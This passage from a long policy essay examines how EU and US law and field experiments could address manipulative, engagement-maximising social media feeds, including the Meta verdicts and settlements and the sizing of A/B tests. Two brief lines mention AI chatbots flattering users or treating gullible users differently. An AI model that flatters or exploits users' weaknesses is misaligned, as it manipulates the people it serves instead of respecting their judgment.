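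Morgan also points out that the Commission could have published guidelines on these risks first, as the DSA allows. It did so for minors in July 2025. Lievens and her co-authors describe these Article 28 guidelines, which recommend turning off autoplay and push notifications by default and not exposing minors to endless scrolling. The guidelines weaken Morgan's objection for children, since TikTok and Meta had seen most of the list months before the findings. They weaken it less for adults, because they only encourage platforms to extend these measures to everyone.

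A vague duty to assess risks helps with detecting unintended influence because it covers features nobody has thought of yet, whereas a list of forbidden features would miss whatever an optimizing system found next. But a company learns what the duty means only when the Commission accuses it of a breach. Morgan suspects that the findings are mainly meant to start a negotiation over design. In its case against X, the Commission took about seventeen months to go from preliminary findings to a final decision. A similar delay here would put the decisions in 2027 or later, not counting any appeals.

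### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, a regulation that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and apply in every member state without national legislation. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), this proposal and the KIDS Act, a recent proposal on children's safety online, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

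The proposal treats manipulative and addictive design separately. Article 10 would forbid any trader to run an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behavior. This would cover the coffee shop, and a confusion audit could provide strong evidence of a breach. The proposal would also write into law that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. A regulator could then argue that a feed distorts people's economic behavior by keeping them on it, even if they buy nothing.

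The proposal would do less for Alice. It extends the definition of a vulnerable consumer to people in circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", which Sibony and colleagues welcome because anyone can be vulnerable at times. A bereavement would probably qualify, but a dull evening at home would not. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission's impact assessment had favored a general ban on personalized advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. However, the proposal's article on personalized advertising restricts only the targeting of minors and the use of sensitive data.

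*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal would let users turn off addictive features. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), written by an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it still leaves too much of the work to users. The effect of pre-ticked boxes on consent to tracking supports this objection. If an addictive feature is on by default, most people may never turn it off.

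The proposal is still far from becoming law. By mid-November, the European Parliament and the member states' governments had not yet taken positions on it, and it would apply only a year after entering into force.

### American law without intent

The main federal consumer law in the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision, whether or not the company meant to mislead them. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The coffee shop's pre-ticked page could be deceptive because many customers didn't notice that they were subscribing, even though the team had good intentions.

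California's false advertising law covers statements that a business should have known were misleading, so carelessness is enough. The state's privacy law goes further and defines a dark pattern by its "substantial effect" of subverting or impairing users' choices, and consent obtained through one doesn't count. New Mexico's consumer law requires a misleading statement to be made knowingly, but the state's courts have read that to include what a business would have known if it had taken reasonable care.

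None of these laws fits a feed well. A feed may show only true posts, which makes it hard to call deceptive, and a regulator who calls it unfair has to prove substantial injury. Plaintiffs have therefore concentrated on negligence and on what companies told people about their products. To prove negligence in California, a plaintiff has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure was a substantial factor in causing harm, even if it wasn't the only cause.

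### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., who testified that she began using social media as early as age six. The suit accused the companies of using practices that addicted children and contributed to mental health problems. TikTok and Snap were also defendants but settled before the trial.

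The jury had to decide whether each company was negligent and whether that negligence contributed to K.G.M.'s condition. According to iDrop News' *The Cost of a Like*, it found Meta negligent for failing to warn users properly about Instagram's dangers, and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent for the design or operation of YouTube. It also found that using the two services was a "substantial factor" in her mental health problems, and awarded her $3 million in compensation, 70 percent from Meta and 30 percent from YouTube. MyNewsLA.com's *Meta to Change FB, IG in Nearly $17B Settlement* (2026) reports that the jury also found malice and added $3 million in punitive damages, split roughly the same way. When iDrop News published its account, the judge had not yet accepted the verdict or entered a final judgment.

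In California law, "malice" can mean intending to harm someone, but it also includes despicable conduct with a willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. The companies could therefore have acted with malice without wanting to hurt her or anyone else. This disregard resembles the recklessness in Baron's account of manipulation, except that Baron's manipulator is careless about someone's ability to make their own decisions rather than their safety.

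Under such a test, an internal memo warning that teenagers can't stop scrolling is evidence that the company knew of the danger, even if the employee who wrote it was trying to fix the problem. This could discourage companies from studying their products. Negligence law reduces this effect because companies can also be liable for dangers they should have known about. The DSA addresses the problem more directly by requiring large platforms to look for risks.

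The verdict shows that a jury thought these companies had been careless and that their products had contributed to one woman's illness. It doesn't show how many other users became ill, which feature was responsible, or whether anyone manipulated her. A company that sells a trampoline without a safety net may be negligent without manipulating anyone. A failure to warn is even further from manipulation by a feed, since it concerns what the company didn't say about the product, not how the product influenced people. Graff also compares harmful online influence to negligence, but he is concerned with a loss of autonomy, whereas the jury compensated K.G.M. for damage to her mental health.

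The finding does help with Graff's worry that no individual at Telos might have foreseen the harm. A jury can ask what a reasonably careful company would have done, without identifying a particular employee who should have foreseen it.

### New Mexico and the Oakland trial

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023 for allegedly violating the state's consumer protection law. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that in summer 2026 a New Mexico judge said Meta had contributed to a youth mental health crisis, ordered it to pay $567 million, and required changes to its apps. Meta said it would appeal. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* covers a separate case, in which a New Mexico judge ruled that Meta had to pay $25 billion for misleading the public about data privacy.

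A larger trial began in federal court in Oakland, California, in August 2026. The states alleged in their October 2023 complaint, quoted in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026), that Meta had used its technology to "entice, engage, and ultimately ensnare youth". *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the central allegation as intentional design with knowledge of the risks. The legal claims were narrower. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of misrepresenting the risks to the public, and about two dozen other states accused it of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta reaches $17B settlement over youth mental health harms*.

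To prove misrepresentation, the states had to compare Meta's statements about its products with the truth. Even a complete victory would therefore have established little about whether Instagram's ranking manipulates people. Jurors heard from two Meta whistleblowers and the states' psychology expert. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, denied hiding safety information from the public.

Meta and more than fifty attorneys general announced a settlement on August 26, the day after Mosseri took the stand, so the jury never decided the case. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It put the cost at up to $18 billion over ten years, while the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives a slightly lower total. Either figure is a little over 1 percent of the $1.4 trillion that Meta had said it might theoretically owe. The agreement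 still needed court approval when it was announced. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that New Mexico and Florida did not join and that thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue.

Under the settlement, users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day that only a parent can lift. Meta also agreed to stop showing them like counts, pause notifications during school hours, block use at night, and offer them a feed that isn't personalized. The time limit deals with two of the Commission's complaints about Meta's existing tools, since teenagers can't dismiss it and parents don't have to set it up. But the non-personalized feed is optional, so many teenagers will probably keep the personalized one.

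### The dispute over causation

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objects to the category of addictive design. Patrick Grady, the think tank's head of European technology policy, says in ITIF (2026) that social media addiction is not a recognized disorder and that the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction. He adds that if a feature is addictive whenever it leads to "compulsive" or "excessive" use, books and television might be addictive too.

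Grady's point about diagnosis is weaker than his point about features. People can use something more than they want to without having a disorder, and Allcott and colleagues measured this without diagnosing anyone. Their method also distinguishes overuse from enjoyable reading, since readers who are glad they stayed up with a thriller wouldn't pay for a device that took it away. But their experiment didn't test autoplay or infinite scroll. The Commission may have evidence about these features in the internal data it obtained. Until it publishes such evidence, critics can reasonably ask how it knows that turning off autoplay would help.

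Even if a feature increases use, the extra use may not make people ill. Someone may scroll for hours because they are already depressed. In court, a plaintiff has to connect a product to the harm done to one person, and no one can observe how that person would have fared without it. The jury in Los Angeles had to make that judgment about K.G.M. from testimony. A regulator who wants to change a feature for everyone can rely on averages, which are easier to establish but don't show who was harmed.

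Personalized recommendations can also help people. Sataua (2026), in *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates*, interviewed Larry Magid, an online safety advocate who sits on two of Meta's advisory councils. Magid switched his Facebook feed to chronological order, found it boring and switched back. He still thinks infinite scroll and autoplay encourage "gluttony", and would prefer less aggressive recommendations that give more weight to the people and interests users have chosen. One person's preference is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the Twitter audit, in which people liked the ranked feed slightly more overall.

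### Free speech

American companies can also argue that choosing what to show people is speech, which the First Amendment protects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own content standards. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs therefore sue over features such as autoplay and notifications, which work the same way whatever users post.

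Companies can answer that features are hard to separate from content. They can argue that nobody would scroll through an endless feed of blank pages, so the harm must come partly from the posts. This is a serious objection to claims about ranking, because ranking is a way of choosing posts. It is weaker against claims about a two-hour limit or a nighttime pause in notifications, because people could still see the same posts at another time.

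The Supreme Court left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior and apply no content standards. Sharely's network is close to that description. Telos could say that nobody there chose what Alice saw and that the network only followed the clicks. That is a good defense against the charge that Telos intended to manipulate her, but it makes it harder to claim that the feed expressed anything Telos wanted to say. Real platforms have less of this problem because their staff also write rules about what to promote and demote. A court would then have to work out whether the harm came from those rules or from the predictions of engagement.

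## Designing a test that covers a whole population of users

Separating the effect of a platform's predictions from the effect of its rules requires changing the predictions, leaving the rules alone and comparing what happens to many users. One user isn't enough, because the explanatory condition and Tarsney's endorsement test both concern what an influence tends to do, and one person's evening is poor evidence of that. With a different feed that evening, Alice might have studied French, or she might have got bored and called Brandon. Nobody can rerun the evening to find out, and her own explanation of why she clicked may be wrong. A few single cases are clear anyway, such as a countdown timer that restarts when it reaches zero.

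### Small chances and small groups

Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, give another reason to study whole populations. Automated influence is their term for using AI to collect and analyze people's data and then target them with something intended to change their behavior. It includes recommender systems, search and personalized advertising. They hold that undermining someone's decision-making power in order to change their behavior counts as manipulation, even if done openly. Decision-making power is roughly a person's ability to choose among their options, given their beliefs, in ways that advance their goals.

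Benn and Lazar think that most people have only a weak complaint about targeted advertising, because it rarely changes what a particular person does and little is usually at stake when it does. But it can also be what they call "stochastic manipulation", which is unlikely to change any one person's behavior but noticeably changes the group's. A campaign that sways half a percent of voters could decide a close election, yet an investigator who interviewed a hundred voters chosen at random would probably find nobody it had swayed.

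They mainly worry that this gives a few people power over everyone else. They don't think it gravely wrongs the individuals, because an attempt to manipulate someone is less disrespectful if it is unlikely to work.

Whether that argument applies depends on whether the effect falls on the same people each day. Suppose a new feed keeps 2 percent of users watching for an extra hour each day. If it is a different 2 percent every day, the average user watches an extra 36 minutes over a 30-day month. If it is always the same 2 percent, each of them watches an extra 30 hours. The daily average across all users is the same in both cases. Benn and Lazar's reasoning applies in the first case, but in the second the feed is almost certain to keep those particular people watching longer, and a company that could identify them would have a much weaker excuse. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to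 follow the same users for weeks and compare their monthly totals with those of a similar group on another feed.

### Why lost autonomy has to be measured

*Autonomy and Online Manipulation* (Klenk and Hancock, 2019), a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that finding manipulation does not establish that people have lost autonomy. If this is right, a test has to check for lost autonomy separately, which takes more work. Klenk and Hancock think that manipulation and lost autonomy are linked in the way that bottles and plastic are. Many bottles are plastic, but we still have to look at a bottle to find out what it is made of, whereas knowing that a man is a bachelor is enough to know that he is unmarried.

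In Klenk and Hancock's example, Johannes creates an app called Breakthrough to free people from social expectations. It reminds users of their goals, points out where convention may have influenced them and prompts them to reconsider. Cordula uses it enthusiastically. She drops several old friends because their friendship now seems merely conventional to her, and she starts training for a triathlon. She responds to reasons and endorses her new life, so she counts as autonomous on two leading philosophical accounts. They still think the app seems to have manipulated her.

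The example isn't decisive, since someone could reply that Cordula is simply persuaded, or that she is less autonomous than she looks. It also fits awkwardly with Klenk's later indifference account, because Johannes seems to have designed the app to show people their reasons. But Klenk and Hancock also argue more generally that whenever someone endorses an action, we can ask how they came to endorse it, and manipulation could have played a part. Asking people whether they approve of how they spent their time therefore can't rule out manipulation by itself.

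Empirical studies of the experiences that make people feel their autonomy is compromised are worthwhile, but feelings are only part of the evidence. Someone who has been skillfully misled may feel entirely free, so a test should also measure what people do and what they understand.

### Two feeds, a pause and a comparison group

A fictional video platform ranks videos by how many minutes it expects each user to watch. To find out what this metric does, its engineers train a second ranking on the same videos but reward it for choosing ones that users say the next day were worth their time. They randomly assign new users to one feed or the other. They train each ranking only on data from its own users, because otherwise the second would learn from habits that the first had created.

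New users are useful because they can say how they want to spend their evenings before either feed has influenced them. They also haven't followed channels that the old ranking suggested. Such follows were a problem for the Twitter audit.

A third group gets the newest videos from channels they chose, and the platform keeps them on this feed for at least a year. Engineers call such a long-running comparison group a holdout. It lets them see effects that develop too slowly to appear in a two-week A/B test.

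Google researchers Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang published a method in 2015 for detecting lasting changes in users. They showed groups of people different search advertisements for a long period, then showed everyone the same ones. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned earlier. Users who had seen more or worse advertisements had learned to ignore them, and Google later halved the advertising load on mobile search. The video platform could likewise give everyone the same feed for a month at the end of its test. If people from the minutes feed still watched more, that feed would have changed either their habits or the channels they follow.

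The engineers then need three kinds of measurement. The platform's records show behavior, such as minutes watched, purchases and visits after midnight. Short quizzes test understanding, much as Willis's audits do for shops, by having users say, for example, which videos were advertisements and how long they think they watched. The engineers also survey users the next day and three months later about whether they are glad they spent the time that way, and compare the answers with the plans users described when they joined. They should survey only a random part of each group, since a question about wasted evenings may lead someone to watch less.

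The platform interrupts half the users in each of the two ranked feeds to see whether the minutes feed depends on a bias. After 20 minutes, autoplay stops and a screen shows how long they have been watching, how long they had planned to watch and why the next video was chosen. One tap lets them continue. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| What the ranking is rewarded for | Minutes a day without the pause | Minutes a day with the pause |
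|---|---|---|
| Minutes watched | 70 | 58 |
| Next-day approval | 55 | 54 |
| Difference | 15 | 4 |

Without the pause, people watched the minutes feed for 15 minutes longer than the approval feed. The pause removed 11 of those extra minutes. If people had stayed because the videos were better, a reminder of the time should have made less difference. Annoyance at the pause probably isn't the whole explanation, because the pause removed only one minute from the approval feed, though the engineers would have to allow for the fact that people who watch for longer see the screen more often. Another group could get a blank pause, to show whether the time to think or the information mattered more.

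This result would support both parts of the explanatory condition, because changing the reward removed the extra viewing, and most of that viewing depended on people not stopping to think. If users of the minutes feed regretted more of their evenings, the feed would do badly on the endorsement test too.

If there is no such drop, the feed could still be manipulating users, because open pressure like Mike's guilt trip and low moods like Alice's can both last through a ten-second pause.

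### Finding 2 percent of users

A harmful effect on a few people is hard to see in an average. If 2 percent of users watch 60 minutes more a day and everyone else watches the same amount as before, the average rises by only 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 minutes. Suppose daily viewing has a standard deviation of 60 minutes, so users typically differ from the average by about an hour. The platform wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise (80 percent power) and accepts a 5 percent total chance of a false alarm in either direction when there is no effect (a 5 percent two-sided test).

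The number of users needed in each arm, meaning each of the two groups compared, is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5 percent test and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. Here this gives 2 × 2.8² × (60 ÷ 1.2)², or about 39,200 users per arm. About 784 of the users on the new feed would be losing an hour a day, and a smaller test would probably miss them.

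If the platform knew in advance which users were susceptible, it could test only them. The difference would then be 60 minutes instead of 1.2, and the same formula would give about 16 users per arm. Finding those 32 people would mean screening around 1,600.

Nobody can identify them that reliably, but even a poor selection method helps a great deal. The platform could select people who say on joining that they find it hard to stop, or who have set time limits. The ranking may also have learned to treat them differently, as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues did with gullible users.

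| Share of the tested users who are susceptible | Average rise (minutes) | Users needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (no selection) | 1.2 | 39,200 |
| 10% | 6 | 1,568 |
| 50% | 30 | 63 |
| 100% | 60 | 16 |

These figures are based on the simplifying assumptions that everyone in the susceptible group gains exactly an hour, nobody else changes, viewing varies equally in both arms, users don't influence each other, and nobody leaves. The formula also works badly for very small groups, because a few people watch videos for most of the day, and one of them could distort the average of a group of 16. A real test of a known group should have many more people.

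If users' viewing in the month before the test explains half of the variation between them, adjusting for it halves the number of users the test needs. But new users have no earlier viewing to adjust for, so the platform has to choose between a smaller test and one that starts before the feed has influenced anyone.

Averages can also hide an effect completely. If the other 98 percent each watched a little over a minute less on the new feed, their losses would cancel out the gains of the 2 percent, and adding more users to the test would not reveal a difference in the average. The platform should also check whether more people have very long sessions on one feed than on the other, and separately analyze groups it has reason to worry about.

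### How subgroup tests produce false alarms

Testing many groups increases the risk of false positives. If the platform tests 20 unrelated groups at the 5 percent level and the feed affects none of them, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A critic who tests enough groups will find one that the feed appears to harm, even if it harms no one. A company can also abuse this fact by dismissing a real effect in one group as chance because its critics tested 20.

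One remedy is to name a few groups before the test starts and explain why each might be vulnerable. Another is to demand stronger evidence by dividing the 5 percent threshold by 20, to 0.25 percent. This raises the number needed for the known group from about 16 per arm to about 30. It would also nearly double the 39,200, which is a much larger increase in absolute terms. The platform could also search for affected groups in one half of its data, then use the other half to test whatever it finds.

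The platform has to group users by what they were like before the test. If it defines heavy viewers as those who watched most during the test, the feed will have affected who is in that group. The heavy viewers on the two feeds may then be different kinds of people, and comparing them would lose the benefit of randomization.

### Users who affect one another

The calculation treats every user as separate, but people send each other videos. If users of the minutes feed share more videos, their friends on the other feed may watch more too, which researchers call interference. That would shrink the gap between the feeds, and the test would understate the effect of giving everyone the minutes feed.

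In 2013, Johan Ugander and three co-authors proposed a partial solution, graph cluster randomization. The platform divides its network of friends into clusters with few connections between them and gives everyone in a cluster the same feed, so most of a user's friends have the same feed as the user.

This requires more users, because friends resemble one another, so each additional friend adds less information than a stranger would. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the size of a cluster and *r* is the correlation between its members' viewing. With clusters of 100 people and a correlation of only 0.02, the multiplier is 2.98, which raises the required sample from 39,200 to about 117,000 users per arm. A large platform has enough users for this, but most university researchers don't.

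Testing a feed on clusters of friends doesn't capture how video makers would respond, because they respond to the ranking that most of their audience has. To capture their response, the platform could switch whole countries or languages to a different feed. It would then have perhaps 20 units to compare instead of thousands, and an election or a heat wave in one country could easily be mistaken for an effect of the feed. The collective trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found among students raises the same issue, since moving one student to a better feed doesn't change what her friends do.

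### People who leave and baselines that people dispute

A feed can also drive away the people it harms, which makes the platform's survey results look better. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users come to regret their evenings on the minutes feed, and 60 of them delete the app before the three-month survey. If everyone else answers, 40 of the 940 respondents will report regret, or about 4 percent instead of 10.

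The engineers should therefore count everyone they originally assigned, including people who now watch for zero minutes, and pay former users to answer the survey. If they can't reach the 60 who left, they can at least report a range for regret, from 4 percent if none of the missing users regret their time to 10 percent if all of them do.

The measured effect depends on which feed is used for comparison, and more data won't settle which one is right. In the invented results, people spend 15 minutes longer on the minutes feed than on the approval feed, but they might spend 30 minutes longer on it than on the holdout's feed of new videos, which some of them will find dull. A company will prefer whichever comparison makes its product look better. Reporting both would show whether the verdict depends on the choice. The approval feed is the more useful comparison for Graff's view, because he asks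 what the company could have refrained from doing, and the engineers have shown that they could run that feed.

The holdout also becomes a worse baseline over time, as video makers and other users adapt to the main feed.

### Who could run it

Only the platform can run the whole test, because it controls the ranking and has the records, but the risk of lawsuits gives it a reason not to. Benn and Lazar compare outsiders to people who suspect that something in the water is making their neighbors controllable but can't check, because only one private company can test the water and it doesn't share its results.

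The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess their own risks and pay for yearly independent audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes one tough audit, in which FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's reasons for not checking ages across its site and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for a second year. But it also points out that the assessments and audits don't address whether companies are keeping users safe. They measure companies against the risks listed in the act. An auditor could ask to see a platform's holdout results, but checking that a company has a procedure for assessing compulsive use doesn't show how much of that use the feed causes.

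Researchers can also get data from users. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) compares three routes that a British taskforce studied. Scraping collects public posts. In data donation, people give researchers their own records from a platform. An independent intermediary could provide data that neither of the other routes can reach. Britain has passed legislation to allow one but hasn't yet set it up. According to *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026), the report concludes that researchers still face significant barriers.

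Data donation suits the questions about understanding and endorsement because donors can also answer surveys. But Boutopoulou describes it as fragmented and mostly retrospective, and a record of what someone watched doesn't show what they would have watched on another feed. Researchers can add a comparison by paying volunteers to switch feeds, as Gauthier and colleagues did on X.

Volunteers are expensive, which limits the size of such a study and therefore how small an effect it can detect. If a study as large as the one on X (4,965 people) split its participants evenly between two feeds, and viewing varied as in the example, it could reliably detect an average rise as small as about 4.8 minutes a day. The average would rise by that much if 8 percent of users each watched an extra hour a day and the rest didn't change. If only 2 percent did, the study would probably not detect the effect.

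### Asking platforms for their own test results

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to the platforms' data. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), researchers apply to the platform for public data. For non-public data, they have to belong to a research organization and apply to a national regulator, which then makes the request to the platform. Both kinds of research have to concern the systemic risks listed in Article 34. The list doesn't name manipulation, so a researcher would have to present it as a threat to something on the list, such as consumer protection.

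The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of data researchers can request, including what individual users saw and did, data used to personalize recommendations, and the results of A/B tests. This is close to what an investigator of Telos would want. A platform can't automatically refuse a request on the grounds that the data are commercially sensitive, but it can object that they don't exist. Article 40 gives researchers access to data but doesn't let them order an experiment, so a company that has never run a holdout has no holdout results to hand over.

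By late 2026, researchers had got very little non-public data this way. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe applying for TikTok data to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on October 28, 2025, the day the application portal opened. On February 19, 2026, the Irish regulator, which handles TikTok, refused because they had failed five of seven conditions. One was proving that they were university researchers, which they failed because their documents weren't in one of the regulator's official languages. Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this and advise others to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

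The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, and were still assessing them. According to Bruns's conference notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said in September that none had yet been approved and that the platforms' catalogues of available data were highly superficial. A researcher who doesn't know which A/B tests a company has run will find it hard to justify asking for data from a particular one.

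Public data are easier to get, though how easy depends on the platform. Bruns reports on Snurblog that X has rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three quarters. The Commission has fined X partly for obstructing this kind of access. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, the decision makes clear that a platform can't reject researchers merely because they have no institutional affiliation. But public posts don't show who saw what, so they are of little use for the test described here.

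The Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to its list of very large services in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Researchers could therefore ask for the results of A/B tests on ChatGPT, including any similar to the one in which users seemed to like the flattering update. With individual records, they could look for a small group whose conversations had changed much more than average. They would still have to find some of those people and ask what they had done on the chatbot's advice.
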